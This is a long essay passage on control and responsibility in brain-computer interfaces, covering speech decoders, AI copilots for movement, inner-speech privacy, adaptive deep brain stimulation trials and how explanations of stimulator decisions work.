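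Newer systems turn brain signals directly into a voice, which leaves users less opportunity to check the output. Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* describes a system from the University of California, Davis, with a 10-millisecond delay and, after a reanalysis, 94% word intelligibility. The same team restored tone and pitch to a trained singer. Users gain control over how they sound, but other people hear a mistake as soon as the users do.

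### Copilots for movement

AI can complete movements as well as sentences. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable BCI that Lee and colleagues developed. The device reads brain activity without surgery, and an AI copilot infers what the user is trying to do and helps move a cursor or a robotic arm.

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, explains how the decoder works. A neural network extracts features from the brain signals, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for following movement through noisy measurements, estimates what the user intends. In simplified form,

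estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The prediction comes from the movement so far, and the measurement comes from the brain signals. K is a number between 0 and 1. When the signals are noisy, K is small and the estimate stays close to the prediction. The prediction therefore influences the cursor's movement roughly as the language prior influences the choice of a word. The decoder also keeps adapting to the user, and the copilot adds its own inference about the goal.

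With this assistance, healthy participants reached 2.1 times as many targets in the same time, and one paralysed participant reached 3.9 times as many. The paralysed participant could not complete a task of picking up and placing blocks with the robotic arm unaided, but succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot.

The cursor results allow a rough estimate of the AI's contribution. For every 10 targets the paralysed participant would have hit alone, they hit 39 with the copilot, so 29 of the 39 hits, or 74%, depended on it. For the healthy participants, the share is 52%. These shares are weak evidence of who was in control, because a copilot could account for 74% of the hits either by steadying a shaky path while the user chose every target or by choosing the targets itself.

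The same question applies to the arm. If a user wants one of four blocks, a copilot that ignored the brain signals and picked at random would be right 25% of the time. If the arm fetched the right block far more often, the user's signals would have to be affecting the choice, unless the copilot could infer the goal from something else. Researchers could check by cutting off the brain signals without flagging the change to the copilot. The review recommends further work on unknown targets and changing surroundings.

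In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee says such a device could restore autonomy by letting paralysed people do daily tasks that they now need caregivers for. That is plausible even if the AI does most of the steering, as long as the person chooses the task.

### Choosing the goal and steering the process

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, explain why people may welcome help with movement but find the same amount of help with speech troubling. People usually move to achieve a goal they already know. The user of a brain-controlled wheelchair wants to reach the other side of the room and may not mind which path the chair takes. If the chair avoids obstacles by itself, the user saves effort and still decides where to go.

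Speech differs from movement because people often have only "hazy intentions" about what they will say. Someone may intend to disagree politely but find the words only while speaking, so the device has no finished sentence to detect and carry out as a goal. The wording also expresses the speaker's character, so a sentence that merely achieves its purpose may not be good enough. Maslen and Rainey conclude that choosing the goal is the most important kind of control for movement, while controlling the process matters more for speech. They call control of the process "guidance control", by which they mean the ability to steer an action while it is under way, a narrower condition than the one Fischer and Ravizza describe.

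Vague intentions also make accuracy harder to define. A device is technically accurate if each stage correctly represents the one before, from the recorded brain activity to the sound. It is semantically accurate if the output matches what the user wanted to say. "I am now ready" is plainly not semantically accurate, because the patient had a clear intention and the output didn't match it. If she had only a vague idea of how to explain her fears, perhaps nobody, even the patient, could tell whether the device had changed her meaning.

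Maslen and Rainey recommend giving users a reliable way to start speech, enough influence over the wording, and a veto that stops speech as it comes out. They accept that more influence over the wording may make the device less efficient. They expected a speech BCI to give its users less control than predictive text on a phone does. A person texting sees the suggested words, can reject them, and has to press "send" before anyone else reads them. Maslen and Rainey assumed that continuous synthetic speech would have no such draft stage. The home system has one because it displays text before speaking, but direct brain-to-voice systems fit their assumption well.

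Their contrast between speech and movement has exceptions. Speech can be practical, as in a request for water, and a gesture or a dance can be as expressive as a sentence. The user's purpose is what matters, and it can change during a conversation. A person might gladly let a language model complete a train booking but want to choose every word of an apology.

A chatbot that drafts whole replies makes speech more like steering the wheelchair. Suppose a BCI user enters "decline, but kindly" and selects one of three drafts. She chose the goal and could have refused all three, so she has good control over whether to send something and what it should achieve, but the model chose the wording. For someone who communicates slowly and with effort, this can be sensible for routine messages. It is less suitable for a message to a close friend, who may care which words are hers.

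### Keeping inner speech private

Users need control over whether the device produces speech at all before they can control the wording. Most speech BCIs decode attempted speech, which is tiring to produce, so researchers have also tried decoding inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves. A device that decodes inner speech could voice something the user meant to keep private.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which directs movement. They found that inner speech produces brain activity similar to that of attempted speech but weaker. For one participant, a simple classifier identified which of seven words she was imagining 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud and 14.3% by chance. Three participants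 used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time, with word error rates of 14% to 33% on a 50-word vocabulary. Two of them tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% and 54%. The participants preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort and was less conspicuous.

Decoders trained only on attempted speech also performed above chance on inner speech, so a device might pick up words that its user never tried to say. But participants produced all of this speech on instruction, and private thought may be different. Kunz and colleagues therefore designed tasks that people would probably solve by talking to themselves. In one, a participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Signals from a speech area revealed the directions while she waited to move, but not when she had to remember a single arrow or a drawing made of three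 lines, although the hand movements were similar. The signal was also stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows as words than when they asked her to picture them. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. A language model that makes "four" more likely after "three" could have produced a rising count by itself, so the researchers used one that contained only number words and treated each word independently of its neighbours. The decoded numbers still rose during the task, which is good evidence that the signal came from the participants.

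Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these reflected the participants' thoughts. A second risk is that a strong language prior could turn meaningless activity into a fluent sentence that other people might mistake for a private thought.

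The researchers tested two safeguards, the first for devices that decode attempted speech. Average brain activity differs between attempted speech and imagined, or inner, speech. Kunz and colleagues call this difference the "motor-intent" dimension. They trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the inner speech as silence. The decoder's accuracy on attempted speech did not drop, and it produced little output during inner speech, but they tested it only on recordings.

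The second safeguard, for devices that decode inner speech, keeps the system locked until the user silently says a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had said the keyword 98.75% of the time. The margin of error that Kunz and colleagues report corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials. The accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake. If the system misses the keyword, the user has to repeat it, but if it detects a keyword the user never said, it may broadcast a private thought. Someone who thinks in words all day would give the system many more than 80 chances to make the second mistake. Once the system is unlocked, the keyword alone also cannot separate intended speech from stray thoughts.

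The home user's "privacy mode" instead stops the recording of his data when he does not want researchers to have it.

### Owning an utterance

When a device speaks for a user, other people need to know whether to treat what it says as her view. Maslen and Rainey hold that the user owns an utterance if she would endorse it on critical reflection, knowing that the device may have influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her lasting values, desires and beliefs. If it does not, she must be able to give another reason for standing by it.

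Ownership in this sense differs from ownership of a body part, and it does not depend on how accurately the device decodes the user's thoughts. A device might decode an intrusive thought word for word, and the user could still disown it. It might also complete a sentence in a way she had not planned, and she could accept the result, as people do when a friend finishes their sentence. If a model has learned her habitual phrases, Maslen and Rainey suggest that having written and endorsed them in the past can be enough to make them hers now. Ownership also does not depend on the sense of agency, since a user may feel detached from the device's voice and still agree with every word.

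Maslen and Rainey recognise a problem with relying on endorsement, which is that people sometimes find out what they think by hearing themselves say it. A user with a hazy intention may hear the model's version and conclude that this is what she meant. Her approval is then weaker evidence, for the same reason that approval is weaker evidence when a system has changed someone's values. Requiring her to reflect on the device's influence helps only if she can find out where that influence was strong, and she cannot tell this from a fluent sentence on a screen. For important decisions, such as consent to treatment, Maslen and Rainey say that others should check the user's wishes more carefully than the definition of ownership requires.

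Endorsing a thought is also different from deciding to say it. In *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, Rainey (2022) imagines a BCI user at a long conference talk. The words "when will this end?" pass through her mind, and the device says them aloud. In one version the thought comes unbidden, and in another she thinks it deliberately, out of frustration. In both, the device has worked as designed, and she has insulted the speaker without meaning to say anything. She might agree on reflection that the talk was too long, but that would not make up for having had no choice about whether to speak.

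Rainey proposes a "first listen", in which the user hears and approves the output before anyone else hears it. This could also catch ambiguous output, such as words the audience would hear as an insult when the user might have been hungry or eager to ask a question. The delay would rule out natural conversation, so a first listen is better suited to prepared statements.

### Responsibility for what a BCI does

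*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) focuses on controllability and foreseeability in assessing responsibility, meaning how far users can control a device and predict its effects. It compares two men who punch someone during an argument and then say they did not intend to. Sam used his own arm, and we would normally reject his excuse. Bob used a robotic arm that responds when he vividly imagines a movement. His excuse deserves investigation because he may have imagined the punch involuntarily, or the decoder may have misread another signal.

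Limited control seems to reduce a user's responsibility, but users know their control is limited, and using an unreliable device anyway may be reckless. Rainey and colleagues resolve this tension by asking why the person uses the device. Nina needs a brain-controlled wheelchair for everyday life, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk. Nina is blameless if the device malfunctioned, but she may be at fault if she ignored a risk she should have considered.

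The same reasoning applies to speech. Suppose a user knows that her device sometimes produces words she did not intend, and she turns off the on-screen check before a tense meeting. If the device then produces an insult to a colleague, she may be to blame for taking the risk. Maslen and Rainey would add that this does not make her blameworthy for the content of the insult, which she neither intended nor endorses.

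Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that it is confused to make blame depend on whether the device correctly decoded the user's intentions, and that we should judge actions through a BCI like actions with any other complex tool. Many people who work with BCIs seem to share this general outlook. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that most BCI researchers in one survey held users responsible for the actions and messages they produce with a device. The same review describes comparisons with responsibility for a car or a dog, but also a proposal to treat unintended actions as defects in the device. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports that a German survey also found strong support for holding users responsible, while users apparently tend to deny responsibility when an action fails or causes harm.

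Rainey and colleagues also treat most BCI actions as ordinary actions, perhaps performed with a complicated tool, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The tool view works well for Nina's wheelchair. We can ask whether she had enough training, knew how often the chair made mistakes and kept a safe distance, without reconstructing her brain activity. The decoder's performance matters more for speech, because blame for an insult usually depends on what the speaker meant. A record showing that the signal favoured one word and the prior favoured another would be good evidence of that. Rathkopf can accept this evidence without holding that a speaker is to blame only if the decoder was correct.

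The comparison with tools is weakest when a thought alone triggers the device. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller imagines Terry, who stands on a skyscraper with a business rival, plans to push him off at some later date, and drops the plan moments later. Barry forms the same plan and would also have dropped it, but his BCI mistakes it for a command to act now, and his prosthetic arms push the rival to his death. The two men differ only by luck, yet Barry seems more blameworthy because he knew that such devices can make this mistake. Miller considers the objection that everyone uses tools that can fail, but answers that other people can form a bad plan without risking that a machine will immediately carry it out.

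*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* recommends a theory on which responsibility depends mainly on intention and less on the outcome. On this theory, Barry and Terry deserve similar blame for the plan. But if responsibility depended only on intention, Nina would bear no blame for harm she caused through carelessness, because she did not intend it.

A duty of care would also demand far more of Barry than of a driver. Drivers can meet theirs by watching the road and maintaining the car, but Barry would have to avoid certain thoughts, which people often cannot do. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a separate, deliberate signal before the device acts, such as the keyword used for inner speech. They are therefore better placed than users to prevent this kind of accident, and if they leave out a workable safeguard, they should bear much of the responsibility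 for the result.

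## Handing adjustments over to an automatic brain stimulator

An adaptive brain stimulator changes its output throughout the day without commands from its user. The user gives up operational control, the moment-to-moment command over the device, but may keep supervisory control by setting its goals and limits, watching it and stepping in when necessary. This can be a good exchange for someone with Parkinson's disease, because a person who can walk to the shops without freezing has more control over their day than one who has to stop and adjust a stimulator by hand. But the exchange is only worthwhile if the device adjusts itself well and the patient can intervene when it doesn't.

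### How the stimulator adjusts itself

Adaptive stimulation uses the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of neurons around an implanted electrode. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medtronic's device processes this signal. The device samples it 250 times a second and calculates its power in a band 5 hertz wide. A clinician chooses the band beforehand, usually around the strongest peak between 8 and 30 hertz, a range that covers the beta rhythm and the slower alpha rhythm. The device then compares the power with one or two thresholds.

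| Mode | Signal power | Change in stimulation | Default time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Above the threshold | Rises to the upper limit | 250 milliseconds |
| Single threshold | Below the threshold | Falls to the lower limit | 250 milliseconds |
| Dual threshold | Above the upper threshold | Rises gradually | 2.5 minutes |
| Dual threshold | Between the thresholds | Stays the same | None |
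| Dual threshold | Below the lower threshold | Falls gradually | 5 minutes |

Engineers designed the single-threshold mode to shorten long bursts of beta activity, which accompany worse symptoms. It responds only after the signal has stayed on one side of the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, so brief fluctuations have no effect. The dual-threshold mode follows slower changes in beta activity, which falls as a dose of medication takes effect and rises as the dose wears off.

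Both rules are simple and fixed, so if the signal drifts over months, a clinician has to reset the thresholds. A learned controller could combine many signals and revise its own rule as it gathered data, but then nobody could predict its response from a short list of settings.

A simple rule can still respond to the wrong thing. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), programmed the commercial dual-threshold system for eight patients. In one patient, walking produced electrical interference that the device counted as beta activity, so stimulation went up whenever the patient walked. Dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much medication or stimulation can cause, is a worse source of interference because it can raise the reading, which makes the device increase stimulation and aggravate the movement. Busch and colleagues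 addressed the problem by taking the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowering the upper limit and making the device wait 3.6 seconds before it responded. The patient could feel that something was wrong, but identifying the cause required a recording in the clinic.

### What the clinician and the patient control

The clinician sets the range within which stimulation can vary. In the procedure that Stanslaski and colleagues describe, the upper limit is the highest safe level that controls symptoms without medication while keeping side effects to a minimum. The lower limit is the weakest level that still controls symptoms when medication is working. It stays above zero because symptoms sometimes returned in an earlier study that let stimulation fall to zero.

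The resulting range can be narrow, giving the device only modest control. Among the patients of Busch and colleagues who stayed on adaptive stimulation and kept the same electrode contact, the lower and upper limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps. These were about 16% below and 12% above their previous fixed setting, which had averaged 2.04 milliamps.

According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), patients can use a handheld controller to adjust stimulation within the clinician's limits and to pause the adaptive mode. Pausing returns the device to a fixed level of stimulation that the clinician has programmed, so a patient who suspects a fault can stop the automatic adjustments without losing treatment. In the main clinical trial, researchers told participants to pause the adaptive mode whenever they felt it was not working well and then to contact their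 clinician. Patients can also mark an episode such as dyskinesia, which saves a 30-second recording for the clinician to examine.

The FDA says the system should not be implanted in patients who cannot operate its controller or get the help they need to do so. The controller gives patients the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Patients' knowledge of the device is more limited, because they usually have to judge it by their symptoms.

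### The ADAPT-PD trial

The largest test of the system so far is the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Neurology*). The trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation, but only 45 reached the evaluation phase. Some of the others had no usable brain signal, some withdrew for practical reasons and a few could not tolerate the adaptive modes. Thirty of the 45 tried both modes for a month each, in random order and without knowing which was active. The other 15 tried only the mode that suited them. In all, 40 people used the dual-threshold mode and 35 the single-threshold mode. The comparison with continuous stimulation was open-label, so participants knew when they had switched to the adaptive treatment.

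Participants recorded their condition every half hour in a diary. The main measure was the number of good hours in a day, when symptoms were under control and dyskinesia was not troublesome. A participant met the target if

good hours with adaptive stimulation > good hours with continuous stimulation − 2

The trial's goal was for at least half of the participants in each mode to meet this target, and 91% did in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode. But someone whose good hours fell from 12 to 10.5 would count as a success. The percentages therefore show that adaptive stimulation was rarely much worse than continuous stimulation for the people who could use it, but they don't show whether it was better.

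The two-hour margin was also a late change. The original target depended on how much participants' results varied, which the FDA found could make a false positive more likely when the results were lopsided. The two-hour margin was stricter, but because the researchers adopted it after the fact, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and drew no formal statistical conclusion from them.

Participants gained an average of 1.3 good hours a day in the dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in the single-threshold mode, according to Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*. The company acknowledges that it cannot claim superiority, because the comparison was neither blinded nor randomised. Results also varied widely between participants. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that the dual-threshold mode was better than continuous stimulation for 22 participants and worse for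 13, while the single-threshold mode was better for 13 and worse for 16.

Medtronic's overview states that 98% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation after 30 days. The figure refers to the 44 of 45 people who chose to stay on it. By then, everyone who found neither mode acceptable was no longer in the trial. Those 44 people are 85% of the 52 who began the setup phase and 65% of the 68 who enrolled. Staying on a treatment is also weaker evidence of preference than saying that one prefers it. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, quotes the researchers' own summary that more than two-thirds of participants expressed a strong or moderate preference for the adaptive settings. The FDA's file, which includes a second group of 17 participants, records four people who left after the evaluation phase because they preferred continuous stimulation.

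Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it. They suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater feeling of confidence or control. If so, the patients were judging the device by their own priorities and not by a single score, as a supervisor should. But in an open-label trial, hope for a new treatment could produce the same preference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to let patients compare adaptive and continuous stimulation without knowing which they were receiving.

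Handing over adjustments also creates work. Busch and colleagues' patients needed almost eight programming visits on average, and one had 13. Six of the eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation. One gave up before programming was complete because the visits were too much trouble when only minor symptoms remained. Another went back to continuous stimulation because of persistent trouble with walking, although this patient's questionnaire answers had improved. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, clinicians go from repeatedly adjusting stimulation by hand to supervising the signal and the thresholds.

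The benefit may not always justify that effort. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describe a device that responded to the length of beta bursts in people whose gait sometimes freezes. It improved their walking, but no more than continuous stimulation did.

### Wanting less control over the device

An earlier study of non-adaptive stimulators measured whether patients gained control over their lives, which ADAPT-PD did not. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to control the stimulator's settings and how much control they had over their lives. Merner and colleagues expected both ratings to rise. Ratings of control over life rose,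 but the wish to control the stimulator fell.

Interviews with 39 of the participants help explain the change. Before surgery, 49% gave reasons for wanting primary control of the settings, and one said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Six months after surgery, 31% gave such reasons. Over the same period, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control beyond an on/off switch rose from 54% to 77%. Many people gave reasons on both sides. To explain wanting only the switch, participants cited trust in the clinical team, satisfaction with the results and fear of harming themselves by choosing the wrong settings.

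People whose sense of control over life rose more also tended to show a larger fall in their wish to control the device, but the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.31. Changes in one rating accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other. Neither change tracked the improvement in movement that clinicians measured. Since nobody in the study could control the settings, there was no comparison group to show what more control would have done. Some participants may simply have stopped wanting something they could not have. The meaning of the ratings may also have shifted, since several people regarded an on/off switch as no control at all before surgery but felt by the end that it gave them primary control.

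The study shows that people who give up control of a stimulator can also gain control of their lives, which is enough to reject the idea that every loss of operational control makes a person less in charge. It doesn't show that giving up control of the stimulator causes the gain.

The result does not apply directly to aDBS, because the participants had handed control to clinicians, who asked them how they felt and changed the settings in response. An aDBS algorithm adjusts stimulation according to beta activity, without input from patients about how they feel. The commercial system keeps part of the relationship with clinicians, because the clinical team still sets the limits and patients still report problems to it. A fully self-adjusting device would lose more of what the participants said they trusted.

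### Being taken out of the loop

In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues warn that a stimulator that adjusts itself may leave the person with no part in the adjustments. They are most concerned about psychiatric treatment, because people normally regard conscious control of their moods and choices as central to being an agent. In response, they draw on a relational account of agency, in which people often act with the support of others, and extend it to neural devices. On this view, depending on a stimulator is not in itself a loss of agency. It matters whether the device supports what the person is trying to do, as it does with help from a friend.

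Brown (2019) argues in *Modulating Agency* that asking whether the user is inside or outside the loop is too crude. A closed-loop stimulator records a signal, classifies it and triggers stimulation, and at each stage designers and institutions have made choices that can affect whether the device supports its user's agency. In Medtronic's single-threshold mode, for example, stimulation changes on both sides of the brain when the signal crosses the threshold on one side. Engineers chose this design partly because the device briefly stops reading the signal after each change, and separate adjustments could have left one side with too little stimulation. The choice affects a patient with symptoms on only one side of the body whether or not they can pause the device.

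People who develop these devices share some of the concern. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on aDBS. Of these, 65% discussed problems with automatic adjustment and programming, and 57% discussed patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. The figures don't show how many considered these problems serious. One researcher said patients could switch to conventional stimulation at any time, which greatly reduced the worry about control. Another reported that patients trusted the people in charge of the device.

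The researchers disagreed about how much control patients should have. One suggested that the device could notify patients before reducing stimulation and let them refuse. Others were wary of giving this power to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose stimulators act on the brain's reward system, because they might overstimulate themselves. They thought people with essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking during movement, could safely have more discretion. Some also wanted limits on clinicians, since a doctor who can turn a device down remotely is controlling the patient's brain. Whether giving patients more control is safer or more respectful therefore depends partly on how the stimulation affects their ability to use that control well.

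### From movement to mood, memory and cognitive control

In Parkinson's disease, patients and doctors mostly agree on the goal, and a patient can see a tremor or feel stiffness regardless of mood. One of the researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues imagined a patient saying that a tremor does not represent them, whereas mood, anxiety and energy are much closer to a person's core. Another pointed out that "normal" is easy to define for a tremor, but not for how much time someone spends worrying about contamination or order.

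The right signal is also harder to find. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity has only limited and inconsistent links with mood and cognition, and describe adaptive stimulation for such symptoms as exploratory. One of the interviewed researchers described the reverse of Richter's funeral example. A device meant to prevent hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, might respond to a patient's enjoyment of a relative's wedding as if it were hypomania, and leave them depressed for the rest of the weekend. The patient could pause the device, but only if they realised that it had caused the change, and low mood has many other possible causes.

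Stimulation intended to treat movement may also affect mood. Among the side effects that the trial's investigators linked to stimulation, the FDA lists one case of apathy while clinicians were setting up the adaptive mode and one of depressed mood during long-term follow-up. Such cases were rare, but because of them, anyone supervising a device for movement should also watch for changes in mood.

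Patients' preferences may carry over to other disorders better than the technology does. Merner and colleagues cite an earlier study of people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, most of whom also wanted the clinical team to control the settings. But that study was small, and the devices were not adaptive. Merner and colleagues warn against applying their results to other disorders or brain regions.

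Experiments on memory show another kind of delegation. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients studied lists of words while a decoder, trained on each person's recordings, estimated how likely they were to remember the current word. When that likelihood was low, the system stimulated the side of the temporal lobe. Patients later recalled more of the words they had studied with stimulation.

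Basu and colleagues applied a similar idea to cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response in favour of a better one. In *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, they stimulated the internal capsule or striatum, deep brain structures connected with the frontal lobes, while epilepsy patients performed a task with conflicting cues. Stimulation improved performance, and had a larger effect when the system delivered it in response to lapses than when it delivered it regardless of how the patient was doing.

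Both experiments are good evidence that timing stimulation to a person's mental state can help on a short laboratory task. They are weaker evidence about control in daily life, because the researchers chose the task and everyone agreed on what counted as doing well. Outside the laboratory, a decoder might detect that someone is about to forget a remark but have no information about whether they want to remember it. Similarly, a system that boosts cognitive control may register a lapse when a student stops revising because they have decided that comforting a friend matters more. These devices could increase a person's control over their life if the person decided when to use them, for instance by switching one on for an hour of study. A device left on all day would apply one standard of good performance to activities that call for different standards.

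### Stimulation that follows the user's own activity

Engineers can also tie stimulation to something the user does. *A machine-learning approach to volitional control of a closed-loop deep brain stimulation system* (Houston et al., 2019) describes such a system for people with essential tremor. Because the tremor appears mainly during voluntary movement, patients don't need constant stimulation. Classifiers trained on each patient's cortical activity detected movements likely to bring on tremor, and the system then increased stimulation. It was active most of the time that participants were moving, and it worked at least as well as continuous stimulation.

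When the user of this system decides to pick up a cup, the stimulation follows. They don't have to think about the device, so they have little direct command over it, but its timing depends on their decision to act. The system therefore tracks a person's reasons more closely than a beta threshold does, since beta activity can rise whatever the person wants to do. It can still miss a movement or respond to one that the person only imagined.

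A stimulator could have users produce a particular brain signal, such as an imagined hand movement, whenever they want stimulation. This would return some operational control to them but require more effort and attention. It would suit tremor better than depression, because a person with severe depression may lack the motivation to ask for the treatment that would restore it. For them, a device that starts automatically and is easy to refuse may preserve more control than one that waits for a command.

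### When delegation is still control

Five conditions determine whether a person who delegates adjustments remains a supervisor. They come from Richter's requirements for delegation and from faults that appeared in practice.

| Condition | Present device for Parkinson's disease | Possible device for mood |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the goal, and the signal measures progress towards it | Largely met for slowness and stiffness, less so for tremor | Not yet met, because no established signal separates illness from an ordinary bad day |
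| The device stays within limits the user has agreed to | Met if the clinician explains the limits | Achievable with fixed limits, harder if a learned controller can change its own rule |
| Someone can notice failures without relying on the device | The patient notices symptoms, and the clinician checks recordings | The patient's judgment may shift with the mood, so another person may have to help |
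| The user can stop the adjustments and return to a safe setting | Met by the pause function | Possible, but stimulation may affect the wish to stop |
| Someone reviews the arrangement and can change it | Met while the patient has access to a specialist clinic | Needed more often, because goals and circumstances change |

Clinicians can meet some of these conditions for the patient, particularly checking the signal, but they cannot accept the goal on behalf of a patient who can decide.

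A patient can also lose supervisory control while the device keeps working exactly as before. Suppose someone with an adaptive stimulator moves to a town where no clinic can reprogram it. The thresholds slowly become outdated as the disease progresses. With no one to act on what they notice, the patient can choose only between a poorly adjusted adaptive mode and an old fixed setting.

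## What users and clinicians need to understand

A patient who supervises an adaptive stimulator has to notice when it fails and know what to do. That takes some understanding of the device, but not necessarily of its algorithm. The patient might accurately predict that the stimulator will make their speech slur at dinner without ever seeing its formula. An engineer who knows the formula could have no idea that this will happen.

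### Four kinds of knowledge

People can ask at least four questions about a system that acts on them:

- How does it compute its output?
- Why did it act just now?
- What will it do next?
- How can I change what it does?

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. Someone who has the formula can work out how a stimulator would respond to any given brain signals, but not what the signals will be tomorrow afternoon. A patient who has learned that stimulation rises as each dose of medication wears off can predict the device well without knowing anything about the formula. Either of them might not know that the handheld controller has a pause function.

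The last two questions matter most for control. A supervisor must judge whether the device's next actions will be acceptable and intervene if they won't be. The reason for a particular action matters when something goes wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause. How the model computes its output matters mainly to the people who build, test and repair it. Researchers at TU Delft who study what users must know to stay in control similarly separate explainability from information that helps users decide how far to trust a system, and from information about when to step in.

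### One decision explained in two ways

Two common types of explanation address why a system acted as it did. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have needed to be different for the system to act differently.

An imaginary stimulator shows what a user can learn from each. It measures beta activity and gamma activity, a faster brain rhythm, on an arbitrary scale and computes

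score = (2 × beta) + gamma

The device stimulates when the score is above 6.5. The patient's usual values are 2 for beta and 2 for gamma, so the usual score is 6 and the device stays off. One afternoon beta is 3 and gamma is 1, so the score is 7 and the device stimulates.

To find the attributions, we compare each signal with its usual value and multiply the difference by the signal's weight:

- beta: 2 × (3 − 2) = +2
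- gamma: 1 × (1 − 2) = −1

Together these account for the whole change in the score (6 + 2 − 1 = 7). The device responded to unusually high beta activity, and unusually low gamma activity partly offset its effect.

For the counterfactual, we keep gamma at 1 and look for the values of beta that would have left the score at or below the trigger:

(2 × beta) + 1 ≤ 6.5, so beta ≤ 2.75

A beta value of 2.75 or less would have prevented the stimulation. So would a gamma value of 0.5 or less, even with beta still at 3. Both counterfactuals are true, so whoever designs the display has to choose which one to show.

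| What the patient might ask | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal pushed the score up? | Beta, by 2 points | Not stated |
| How close was the decision? | Not stated | Beta was 0.25 too high |
| Why was beta high? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did I need the stimulation? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What can I do about it? | Not stated | Not stated |

Gamma's contribution of −1 is negative only because gamma was lower than usual. In this formula more gamma always means a higher score, but the minus sign is easy to misread as meaning that gamma activity suppresses stimulation.

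The result also depends on the comparison. Suppose the clinic compares the afternoon with that morning, when beta was 3 and gamma was 0. The morning score was also 6, but in this comparison beta contributes nothing and gamma contributes +1. Both sets of attributions are correct, even though the first attributes the change to beta and the second to gamma. A display therefore has to show which baseline it uses.

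The counterfactual has a different weakness, because nobody can lower beta to 2.75 without changing anything else. If medication lowers the patient's beta to 2.5 but raises gamma to 2, the score is again 7 and the device still stimulates.

Both explanations are limited to the formula. Beta may have been high because the last dose of medication was wearing off, or because walking caused electrical interference, as happened to one patient with the commercial system. The numbers would be the same in either case, and the patient can't tell from them whether to ask for a different setting. A trigger of 7.5 would have kept the device off that afternoon, but it might also keep the device off when the patient needs it. The clinician needs a record of symptoms to choose between the two settings.

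### Why attributions for deep networks are less secure

Given the comparison, the attributions for the imaginary stimulator are exact because its score is a weighted sum, so one extra unit of beta always adds 2 points. In a deep neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, and when it does, there is no single correct way to divide a change in the output among the inputs.

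Multiplying the two signals is enough to create the problem. If the score is beta × gamma, with the same usual and current values as before, it falls from 4 to 3. If we change beta first, beta contributes +2 (from 4 to 6) and gamma contributes −3 (from 6 to 3). If we change gamma first, gamma contributes −2 (from 4 to 2) and beta contributes +1 (from 2 to 3).

SHAP, a widely used method from game theory, assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026, *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*). It calculates these numbers by averaging over all possible orders, which here gives +1.5 for beta and −2.5 for gamma. Averaging is a fair convention, but it doesn't show which signal was responsible, because the two changed together in the patient's brain.

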